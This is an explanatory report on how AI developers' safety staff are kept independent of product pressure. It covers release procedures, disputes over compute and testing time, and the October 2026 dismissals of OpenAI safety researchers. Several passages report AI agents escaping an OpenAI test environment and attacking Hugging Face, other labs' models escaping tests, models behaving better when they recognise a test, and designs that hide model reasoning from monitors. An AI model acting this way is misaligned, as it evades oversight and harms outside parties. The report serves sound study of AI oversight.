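# Institutional protections that keep AI safety staff independent of product pressure

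## Who are the safety staff at an AI developer, and what does independence mean for them?

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Their safety staff are the employees whose job is to find, measure or reduce the dangers of the company's own systems. The executives who decide when a model goes on sale also set the safety staff's budgets, judge their work and can fire them. Product pressure is any push from revenue, launch dates or competition that makes safety work shorter, weaker or less openly reported. Safety staff are independent to the extent that they can do their work and report their findings without product pressure changing either.

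On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge that uses the US administration's new term for AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, they promised controls on their models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that they have since accepted deadlines of 31 December 2026 for the internal team and the auditor and, if they can manage it, 31 January 2027 for a meeting of the board committee. None of the deadlines is for a rule on who may dismiss members of the internal team.

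### The jobs

Evaluators try to learn what a model could help a dangerous person do. OpenAI's biological tests, for example, cover five stages, from the idea for a weapon to the release of the agent. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), evaluators test a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of it. They back up automated tests with slower work, such as laboratory studies and sessions with outside experts. Much of the skill is in elicitation, or getting the best possible performance out of the model, and OpenAI treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do.

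Alignment researchers study whether a model pursues the goals people intend, including when it could deceive them. Safeguards engineers defend against misuse by training the model to refuse harmful requests, running automated filters on requests and answers, and banning abusive accounts. Monitoring teams watch systems in use and, increasingly, activity inside the company. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a planned "eyes on everything" state, in which AI searches logs of all critical development work for worrying behaviour by models and human insiders. Internal monitoring is awkward for staff because they have to watch colleagues, some of whom may have a say in their promotion.

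Other staff write the safety reports, both the internal ones that executives read before a decision and the public one, usually called a system card, that comes out at launch. Someone also has to coordinate all this work. When OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness in December 2025, the job covered misuse, cyber threats and other risks that might emerge as models grew more capable, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025).

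### From training to release

OpenAI's published procedure runs in this order:

1. Engineers train the model and evaluators run automated tests on it, sometimes on an unfinished version.
2. Evaluators send the results, in a Capabilities Report, to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders. The group judges whether the model has crossed a danger threshold, or asks for deeper tests.
3. For a model over the threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. It covers the ways harm could come about, how well each defence works and how much risk remains.
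4. The group recommends release, more testing, or different safeguards or conditions.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, decides whether to launch and accepts the remaining risk.
6. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

The thresholds concern harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The group's recommendation is not binding. Company leaders appoint its members for one-year terms, and OpenAI says that leaders can decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". The procedure also does not require a launch to wait for the board. In 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet new legal requirements, but it still refers readers to the older document for how deployment decisions work.

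Anthropic's experts instead draft its main safety document, the Risk Report, every three to six months. It covers all the models in use, and they write a separate analysis when the company releases a markedly more capable one. Colleagues criticise the draft, and then the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is good enough and what it means for deployment. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, learn of the decision afterwards. The report needs their approval only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rival models pose the same danger anyway.

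Safety decisions can happen fast. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after tests over the previous few days, it could no longer rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking ability. Critical is the top danger level in the company's framework. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company released Astra on 3 September with stronger protections, as its first model at that level. Any argument about whether the protections were good enough had to take place within those 27 days.

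### How product pressure reaches safety staff

An executive who wants a quicker launch can often get it by cutting testing time, without ordering anyone to hide a result. Rushed capability tests make a model look safer than it is, because evaluators with fewer days find less of what it can do. In its running history of its policy, Anthropic (2026) says it finished a round of tests in 2024 three days past its own three-month limit, and that the extra days made the tests better. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation". The longer interval gives testers more time, but it also allows more development between tests.

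Computing power matters as much as time, because safety research needs the same chips that train and run the products. OpenAI had promised 20% of its computing power to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI much smarter than people. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024, complaining that it had been "struggling for compute", according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Sam Altman, the chief executive, did not dispute this in his reply and conceded that there was "a lot more to do", according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). Under the company's current framework, the chief executive or a delegate makes launch decisions and also funds the safety work that informs them.

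Pay is a less visible source of pressure. An evaluator who owns shares in the company loses money if a delay lowers the share price, and the manager who reviews the evaluator's performance may have a launch date to meet. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, said he gave up his equity to be free to criticise the company later. In *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, Caputo (2024) proposes paying for safety teams from a fund that does not depend on the company's growth.

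Staff also cannot report problems they don't know about. OpenAI employees may ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, with limits on very sensitive material, but whoever writes the summary chooses what to include. Caputo, a legal researcher, finds the same problem at board level. The directors rely on the safety teams and the advisory group to understand the risk, and the chief executive picks the group, so a board that wanted to check the chief executive would be relying on information from the chief executive's own appointees.

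Limits on speech are harder to judge because some of them are sensible. A detailed account of how a model helped to design a weapon should stay secret. But a confidentiality rule broad enough to protect that account can also cover an embarrassing test result. Non-disparagement clauses, in which an employee promises not to criticise the company, have no similar justification where safety is concerned. Anthropic has committed not to use them in a way that would discourage staff from raising safety concerns in public.

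A company can also remove safety staff by dismissing them, or by disbanding their team while everyone in it keeps a job. OpenAI closed its Superalignment team in 2024 and spread the work across its research groups. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had done much the same to its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies this. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the company says that its leads for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risk and for AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety. Constantin worried that no single team any longer "holds the whole picture".

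Companies that spread safety staff across the firm argue that their work does more good there than in a separate team. Critics answer that only a dedicated team gets resources and a say in decisions. Both may well be right, since an evaluator inside a product group probably sees the product earlier and more closely, but also answers to someone whose success depends on shipping it.

### Three protections, and why one is not enough

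A consent right requires a named person or body to agree before a step such as a release can go ahead. An inspection power is a right to see systems, records and people without the permission of those being inspected. Protected standing means limits on dismissing, demoting or penalising someone for how they do a safety job.

Existing proposals suggest what the last two would contain. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want outside auditors to have access to model internals, training processes, computing power allocation and governance records, and to interview staff. They propose outside auditors because they distrust companies "checking their own homework", but an internal evaluator would need much the same access. For standing, Caputo's model is the US Federal Reserve, where governors serve staggered 14-year terms and a president can remove them only for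 cause. Caputo would protect members of OpenAI's safety teams against removal and have the board ratify their appointment.

Veto power, access to tests and job security each cover a gap that the others leave open. Someone who holds a veto but cannot see the tests has no basis for refusing. Full access is of little use to employees whom managers can dismiss for using it, and most of them will learn to use it sparingly. Job security alone does not let staff find faults or delay a launch.

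In a hypothetical example, Ines, an evaluator at an AI developer, is testing a model that launches on Thursday. On Tuesday afternoon she discovers that the filter against hacking requests fails when the request is inside a long uploaded file. In four of her eleven transcripts, the model writes a working attack. The safety report that the executives read last week does not mention the problem.

Suppose first that Ines has no protection. Her manager tells the launch lead about the fault, and the launch lead asks whether it is reproducible. To answer, Ines needs several hundred more runs, but engineers have already moved the computing power to the launch. By Wednesday evening the fault is listed as a known limitation, to be fixed after release. With her performance review three weeks away, Ines does not write to the board. The model ships with the fault even though nobody has lied.

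Suppose Ines, a safety employee, has only a consent right, so the launch needs her signature, and she withholds it. On Wednesday the launch lead tells her that engineers have repaired the filter and shows her a slide with a 99% pass rate. Ines has no right to run the repaired version or read the logs behind the slide, so she can only sign on trust or refuse without evidence. If she refuses, her manager can move her to another project that night and let her successor sign.

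With only an inspection power, she opens the repaired version herself and finds that the filter still fails on the longest files. She also finds a ticket from March in which another team reported the same fault and closed it. She writes an excellent memo. Nobody has to wait for it, and the model launches on Thursday morning. A month later the company accuses her of misusing confidential material. (OpenAI gave mishandling of sensitive information as its reason for dismissing three safety employees in October 2026, a reason they dispute, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).)

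If Ines has only protected standing, she can object in the launch meeting, and she does. The launch lead replies, correctly, that eleven runs prove very little, and she has no way to get more. The model ships. She keeps her job, and the minutes record her objection, which a director or a court may later read.

With all three protections, she withholds her signature on Tuesday, tests the repaired version on Wednesday and shows the engineers the gap that remains. They close it, she tests again, and she signs on Monday. The launch slips by four days, and her manager is not allowed to punish her for it, however annoyed. But she also needed computing power for several hundred runs, which none of the protections supplies, so a company could respect all three and still leave the work without the resources it needs.

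### Being independent, being right and having the final say

If Ines had instead learned on Wednesday that the fault came from her own test script, which had switched the filter off, she would have been independent but wrong, and the company would have lost a day or two. Independence removes a bias towards launch but doesn't prevent ordinary mistakes. Anthropic's review of its 2024 tests found that testers had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model make several attempts and counting the best, and the company's account did not attribute the omission to commercial pressure. Caputo accepts that independent safety teams would slow a company down and use resources that could have gone into useful products. The case for accepting those drawbacks is weaker if nobody checks the independent teams' work.

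A person can be fully independent without having the final say in a disagreement. Ines's board might overrule her on Thursday because, for example, the new model also closes a worse security hole in the old one. A consent right can bind the executives and still leave the directors free to overrule her. She remains independent as long as the directors hear her finding unedited and keep her in her post afterwards. There is a reasonable argument for this arrangement, since directors answer for the whole company and an evaluator looks mainly at the danger. The argument is much weaker for letting a chief executive with a launch date to meet overrule her.

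Safety staff can also have a say in the outcome without any secured independence. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer shares the decision on risk and deployment with the chief executive, and so has much more authority than OpenAI's advisory group. But the governance section of Anthropic's policy includes no terms for appointing or removing that officer.

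## What has happened when safety staff and product goals collided?

Timnit Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team in 2020, but nothing secured her influence there. Late that year she and several colleagues wrote a paper on the dangers of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. Google was already using such models in its search engine. Managers told her to withdraw the paper or take the Google employees' names off it. She asked who had reviewed it and why they objected, and wrote that if she got no answer she would agree on a date to leave. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru says Google fired her. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told staff that the paper had arrived too late for a proper review and had ignored relevant research.

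More than 2,000 Google employees signed a letter protesting Gebru's departure. In February 2021 the company also dismissed her co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, who had reportedly been searching her own messages for evidence of how managers had treated Gebru. Google said it dismissed Mitchell for moving confidential files out of the company. It did not cite the content of the research as the reason for either departure. Google's power over Gebru came from its right to approve papers before publication. At OpenAI the disputes have been about computing power, testing time and the rules on confidential information.

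### Computing power

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 under Jan Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date, spread over four years. That amount would shrink as a share of the company's total as it acquired more chips, and OpenAI did not commit to any amount for the first year. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing people who knew the team's work, that managers had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that it had never come near the promised share. Sutskever and Leike both resigned that month, and OpenAI closed the team.

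Five senators took up the matter that summer, according to DailyAI's *Senate probes OpenAI's safety and governance after whistleblower claims* (2024). In their letter, on the U.S. Senate website (2024), they first asked whether OpenAI planned to honour the pledge. Altman then wrote on X that the company would give at least 20% of its computing power to safety efforts "across the entire company".

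In 2023 OpenAI promised a named team a share of its chips, and the team's leaders could say whether they had received it. The new promise is a company-wide share for whatever managers class as safety work, which could include filters that a product needs before it goes on sale. OpenAI has not published a breakdown that would let an outsider check either promise.

The Superalignment case is fairly well documented for a dispute of this kind, since Leike complained under his own name and Altman did not contradict him. It is still hard to say how much of the team's chip shortage was due to product demands, because nearly every research team in the industry was short of chips at the time. A company can leave its safety researchers short without anyone deciding to, by letting every team compete for the same chips and ranking requests by expected revenue.

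### Testing time

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI's leaders had rushed testing of its GPT-4o model to meet a May launch date, despite employees' concerns about the schedule. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company "didn't cut corners" but recognised that the launch had been "stressful for our teams" (Press Herald, *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff*, 2024). Both accounts could be accurate, because staff can complete every required test and still have too little time to investigate an odd result.

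A more serious case came two years later. The New York Times obtained emails in which two OpenAI employees warned top executives that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. Executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could ship on time, according to the Times report, which DT Next published in India as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*. The employees say the company added no security measures. Months later, in July 2026, hundreds of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke out of an OpenAI test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI says it has internal channels for safety reports and takes every report seriously.

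Reporters saw the emails, so there is little doubt that the warning took place. Whether heeding it would have prevented the attack is a separate question, on which OpenAI has supplied some evidence. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, reports the company's announcement at the end of October that it had replayed the incident through its new monitoring system, which flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. The engineers built the monitor after the attack, so they already knew what an attack looked like. Even so, 30 hours is a wide margin, and it suggests that the two employees had been asking for something useful.

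California sued OpenAI over the attack on 16 November. The state's lawyers argue in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the company ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. Attorney General Rob Bonta blamed a company culture that puts growth and fast development ahead of safety, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI answered that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major lab has found. No court has ruled on these claims yet.

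Researchers have also won a dispute over the timing of a release. In autumn 2026 OpenAI announced that it would not release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its own researchers had raised security concerns. It had already paused training of its most advanced models. By the time of the announcement, the Hugging Face attack was public and members of Congress were writing letters, so the researchers had outside pressure on their side that the two employees had lacked a few months earlier.

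### Confidentiality and the dismissals of October 2026

AI developers have good reasons to keep their model designs secret, but safety staff sometimes need to discuss the dangers of those designs with outsiders. OpenAI has fired staff over this conflict more than once. In April 2024 it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on the Superalignment team, over an alleged leak. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He has long maintained that the company's real objection was to his taking security concerns to the board.

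Around 1 October 2026 the company dismissed three safety employees on the same day. They were Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

Korbak and Balesni specialised in monitoring chains of thought, the text in which many current models work through a problem before they answer. Safety staff search this text for signs of cheating or deception, and monitorability is the degree to which this works. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, the two led a paper urging companies to preserve monitorability. Their co-authors included Wang and people from several rival developers. At OpenAI, Korbak worked on why monitorability had dropped in models of the Astra class, and Balesni tested whether models behave as their developers intend. Wang, who had led a team at the UK government's AI Security Institute, co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe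 enough to use. She also coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety research can catch up. In July 2026, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition calling for pacing.

The Wall Street Journal gave the fullest account of the months before the dismissals, an article that also ran in the Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. That summer, staff at several AI companies were discussing designs that would let a model reason for longer while writing down less of its reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI under control, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI chat channel whose two dozen members included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal.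 He says that he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, that OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt, and that he gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Managers and staff disagreed about how much METR should see. Mia Glaese, the vice president for research and safety, wanted to keep the company's intellectual property from outsiders, while Korbak argued internally that METR would not get enough access. OpenAI settled on a limited inquiry. A September letter to the company, posted on the U.S. Senate's website (U.S. Senate, 2026), cited a New York Times report that OpenAI had set the terms of the audit and released data on only a single week. METR had contracted Greenblatt, a public critic of opaque designs, to help read the records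 for the inquiry, which led to a report in late August. Korbak talked to Greenblatt on OpenAI's own chat system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report confused. OpenAI opened an inquiry into the leak, and its security staff called in Korbak, Balesni and Wang, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see their chats with him. The investigators found that some of the phones' owners had set messages to Greenblatt to disappear. Greenblatt denies being the source. About a week later OpenAI called the three researchers to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them. A guard took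 Korbak's badge and walked him out of the building.

### OpenAI's reason and the researchers' answers

OpenAI has kept to one general reason, that the three mishandled sensitive information and broke its trust. It told the press that it had found repeated violations by all three, that these went beyond their contact with an outside evaluator, and that raising safety concerns played no part in its decision. Korbak, Wang and Balesni responded on 8 October in a four-page letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and in posts and interviews. The table sets out each side's position on the specific allegations and rumours.

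| Matter | What OpenAI has said | What the researchers say |
|---|---|---|
| The leak about Astra | It suspected them during its inquiry, but has not publicly accused them of this leak | They were not the source and don't know who was. The article damaged their own work on an agreement between companies |
| Korbak's contact with METR | It does not link the dismissals to METR | A manager told Korbak, without details, that this was the reason. Talking to METR was his job, and the company was still writing the rules as the investigation went on |
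| Signal and disappearing messages | It had not approved Signal, but this was not the only reason | Disappearing messages are a normal security precaution in Silicon Valley |
| Balesni's work with other companies | It has not discussed this in public | He kept his managers informed, worked with board members and executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing anything |
| An executive's email | It had no problem with Wang's access as such | Wang had access for recruiting and asked for its removal, which the IT department never carried out. She opened one sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes |
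| A confidential board-level memo | It has not discussed this in public | They know of it only as a rumour, and nobody raised it with them |

I think the table's answers on Signal and the email are the most important to read closely, because the two sides agree on most of the facts there.

 

Nobody disputes that Korbak messaged an outsider on an app the company had not approved, or that some of the messages no longer exist. An employer investigating a leak to that same outsider could reasonably find this alarming. OpenAI said it had no problem with Wang's access to the executive's email, so its complaint was probably about how she used that access. Wang says managers told her she had opened the email repeatedly, but she says she opened it once, by accident. Server logs would probably settle the matter, but only OpenAI has them.

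### What OpenAI has not disclosed

OpenAI has not publicly said what information the three mishandled, who received it, which policies they broke or whether any damage resulted. The researchers say they have never received a written explanation. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company spoke of a "pattern of misconduct" without giving specific reasons. The security team also questioned other people. If any of them had used disappearing messages and kept their jobs, the company would need to explain why it treated these three more harshly.

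OpenAI's silence about its reasons for the dismissals is weak evidence either way. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, sharply criticizes the company but accepts that an employer with good reasons for a dismissal may have legal and ethical grounds for keeping them private. He also suggests that OpenAI became more cautious because, in 2024, it told Aschenbrenner exactly which act had led to his dismissal and looked worse for it.

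Korbak believes the real reason was his months of warnings about monitorability. According to the Associated Press (2026), Balesni wrote that OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The timing lends this some support. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, points out that the dismissals came two days after OpenAI's president signed the White House accord, which promised outside auditors, and that one of the three had been working with such an auditor. But the leak inquiry began in September, so dismissals around 1 October would also be expected if the company was simply acting on its investigators' findings.

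Korbak had openly criticised OpenAI before the dismissals. He once posted that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and very happy to be allowed to say so. This is some evidence that criticism alone did not cost him his job, but managers tired of a critic could still have enforced a rule against him that they would have overlooked in someone else. Balesni himself has been unsure. In a later post, quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, he wrote that part of him hoped it was only a badly run investigation by paranoid people short of sleep after a hard summer.

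All three had some form of permission to work with outsiders, but no clear written rule set its limits, so the company could decide afterwards what counted as a breach. Clear rules, written reasons and a hearing before someone outside the management line would have produced a record that a director or a court could examine, though they would not have settled in advance who was right.

### The letter, the fear and the replies

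The three addressed their letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, because these bodies oversee safety at OpenAI. They asked the company to keep its promise to place outside auditors inside the organisation, to avoid developments that make models harder to monitor, and to write down how employees may work with outside safety groups. They did not ask for their jobs back. They closed with "OpenAI is nothing without its people", the slogan staff used in November 2023 when they backed Altman against the board.

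The three dismissed employees worried most about the effect on colleagues. They wrote that staff could no longer tell what was allowed if conduct that had been normal in September was a reason for dismissal in October. Korbak told the Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. Wang feared that employees would be too frightened to tell auditors what was really going on. The evidence for this fear comes almost entirely from the three. Current employees have said very little in public, which could reflect fear or ordinary reluctance to discuss a colleague's dismissal. Even if OpenAI had good reasons for the dismissals, at least some employees are probably afraid, because nobody outside management knows what the three did wrong and so nobody can be sure of avoiding it.

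OpenAI replied in an internal memo that it shared with reporters. According to KJZZ, an unnamed research leader wrote that the company "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations and did not dismiss people for raising concerns. The three had also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to cut off METR, but so far it has not. Later in October, OpenAI disclosed a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood worked inside the company to assess its safety systems, although METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings. At about the same time, Anthropic announced that it would give METR's staff access similar to its own employees', except to the designs of its models. OpenAI's leak inquiry also concerned model designs, so outside auditors may face similar limits at both companies.

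On 29 October twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that was a reason for dismissal, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. They asked the company to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information, and to answer by 13 November. Constantin reports that they also complained that OpenAI's reply to an earlier letter had left out the two employees' warnings about monitoring. A congressional letter has no power to reinstate anyone. As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that the three researchers have sued or that the bodies they addressed have replied to them.

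### Closed teams and public exits

Some companies have reduced the standing of safety work without dismissing anyone. In February 2026 the newsletter Platformer reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Mission Alignment team, six or seven people who explained the company's mission to staff and the public. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist", and the company described the change as routine reorganisation. The team did not test models, so its closure matters less for safety than the end of Superalignment or the reported break-up of the Preparedness team, but like them it had a duty other than developing products.

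The reports about xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, are more drastic. In the same month, The Verge quoted former employees who said that xAI no longer had a functioning safety organisation and that Musk was pushing to make its chatbot, Grok, less restrained. Musk replied that safety was everyone's job and did not belong in a separate department. The former employees spoke anonymously and Musk did not say who at xAI could delay a release, so outsiders have little evidence beyond Grok's behaviour.

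Other staff have left in protest. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 because they thought OpenAI's leaders put commercial growth ahead of safety. David Robinson, who led OpenAI's work on safety transparency, resigned in October 2026 after more than three years and explained why in The Atlantic. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*, he argued that the company fixes problems only after they appear, which makes failures certain. He wanted it to learn from nuclear engineering and aviation, where engineers add backups so that no single fault leads to disaster. He thought he ought to have stayed to fight for this but found it next to impossible at the speed the company was moving. A rule against dismissal would not have solved this problem, because Robinson blamed the company's pace and did not describe a manager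 silencing him.

A resignation can also sway company leaders when years of internal argument have not. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned publicly soon after METR published its findings on Hugging Face, warning that some AI researchers saw a meaningful chance that their products would wipe out humanity. Amodei and Altman endorsed the idea of pacing in the weeks that followed. But Coxon could apply this pressure only once, and Anthropic lost a researcher.

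By November the disagreement had spread well beyond those who left. Axios interviewed more than 20 people familiar with internal discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic and found researchers and executives split over how fast to go, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026). Some staff thought that companies should pause training new models, while others were confident that people could stay in control. Much of the worry was about unreleased models, which can recognise a test and behave better during it. Amodei said that Anthropic would not speed up training or deployment until it was confident in its models' safety, and promised not to yield to business or political pressure. Because some researchers also disagree with each other, a manager who overrules one safety researcher may be agreeing with another.

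### Why the known cases are a skewed sample

Disputes become public when someone resigns, loses a job or talks to a reporter, but usually not when a manager agrees to another week of testing. GPT-6.1 Astra is a rare case in which staff objections stopped a release and the company announced it, which it did while under investigation. There may be dozens of smaller successes and quiet defeats that outsiders haven't heard of. Defeats are particularly likely to have gone unreported before 2024, when OpenAI's exit agreements threatened the shares of people who criticised it. Altman retreated from that policy, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024).

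OpenAI also accounts for most of the cases, for at least two possible reasons. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times that very bad security was in some sense a problem specific to the company, though he thought its rivals were not much better. Alternatively, OpenAI's staff may be more willing to talk, or more reporters may be asking them. Google, Meta and Anthropic have all disclosed that their own models escaped from tests and attacked outside systems, but no comparable story has emerged of staff at those companies warning about it beforehand. Either nobody warned managers, or managers listened too late, or the warnings have not become public.

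The cases also vary in quality as evidence. Emails that reporters have read support the claim that executives put a launch date ahead of monitoring. Leike's public complaint, Altman's partial concession and Fortune's unnamed sources support the claim about computing power. The two accounts of the motive for the October dismissals are incompatible, and only one side can open the file. A count of how often safety staff object, and how often their objections change a launch, would be more informative about product pressure than any of these stories, but no frontier developer appears to publish one.

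## Who can stop a release today, and what are safety staff allowed to see?

OpenAI's chief executive makes the final decision on a release unless the board steps in, while Anthropic's chief executive shares that decision with the Responsible Scaling Officer. Under both companies' published rules, the people who test a model cannot block its release.

Those rules are in frontier safety frameworks, in which companies set out the catastrophic dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The table compares OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 15 April 2025) with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 8 July 2026).

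| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Evaluators on the staff, plus outside testers when the company thinks a launch warrants them | Staff experts, who write up the results in a Risk Report |
| Who advises | The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders | Colleagues who criticise the draft report, and sometimes outside reviewers |
| Who decides | The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
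| Who can overrule | The board, whose Safety and Security Committee can review decisions | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve some reports, but learn of most decisions afterwards |
| Who appoints | The chief executive or a delegate picks the advisory group, for one-year terms, and its chair | No rule for the officer |
| Who removes | No rule | No rule for the officer |

OpenAI's document is more than a year older than the other. When OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May, it described the older document as still the foundation for managing the most serious risks, but three months later it announced a rewrite.

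### Where advice becomes consent

OpenAI's advisory group settles some questions itself. It approves the company's threat models, which describe how an AI system could lead to a catastrophe, and in doubtful cases it decides whether the framework covers a model. The second power matters because a model outside the framework can go on sale without a Capabilities Report.

The group only makes recommendations about releases. Its chair makes any final decision the group needs, so a chair could back a launch that most members opposed. OpenAI also asks the group to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This is reasonable advice for any safety team, but it means a member who wants a long delay must first explain why a smaller measure would not be enough.

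The next step up is the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can demand information from the executives whose decisions it reviews. The framework has no step at which evaluators or the advisory group report directly to the committee. Employees who think the company has broken its own rules can use its procedure for raising concerns, and OpenAI promises to investigate. The three safety researchers dismissed in October 2026 addressed the committee in their letter, after they had lost their jobs.

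Since the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI has required a model to pass a safety review before it moves from research to use inside the company, and again before customers get it, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026). The strength of this check depends on who carries out the review. OpenAI says the review's conclusions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, so the group does not necessarily see all of them.

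OpenAI's 28 September proposal, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, would go further by making structured safety documentation a condition of continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for success. According to thezvi's summary in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the guidelines call for approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. They also allow for dissent through "pre-mortems", in which people imagine that a project has failed and explain why.

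If OpenAI makes all three signatures compulsory, its head of safety will have a binding right to withhold consent during training, well before the pressure of a launch date. For now these are guidelines, and the company is still working on a framework to turn them into rules. thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff, so that one level of management does not hold all the power. That concern seems fair, because a head of safety is also a manager and has to get along with the other two signatories.

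Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer already has something close to a consent right. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust have a similar right over any Risk Report that relies heavily on the argument that rival models are just as dangerous.

OpenAI allows itself to use the same argument if it judges that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announces the change, and stays more protective than the rival. These conditions are sensible, but nobody outside management has to agree beforehand that the company has met them.

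According to Anthropic's log of policy changes, since 29 April 2026 the Trust can request an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the company's choice of reviewers. The company must also brief the Trust regularly. The outside reviews give the Trust a source of information other than the executives, which OpenAI's committee does not have under the *Preparedness Framework*.

### A written rule to stop

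OpenAI's framework appears to include an automatic stop. If a model reaches the Critical level, the company must halt further development until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level. As of April 2025 it had not specified any, but it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before building one.

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it would rewrite its Preparedness Framework, 11 days after warning that its Astra model might be Critical for hacking. By then it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, and its largest planned run was still on hold. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that many other research projects related to Astra or hacking also had to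 wait until they met a tougher security standard.

According to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Mia Glaese, the vice president for research and safety, said staff could not continue this work until it met the new requirements, however long that took. OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model was Critical, and it released Astra two days later.

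The written rule probably had some effect, because OpenAI stopped valuable work that a company without such a rule would have found easier to continue. But OpenAI was revising its safety standards while it prepared the model for sale, and under the framework its own leaders had the final say on whether the safeguards were good enough. The new standard could still be excellent, but outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI raised its safeguards to the right level or chose a standard it could meet by September.

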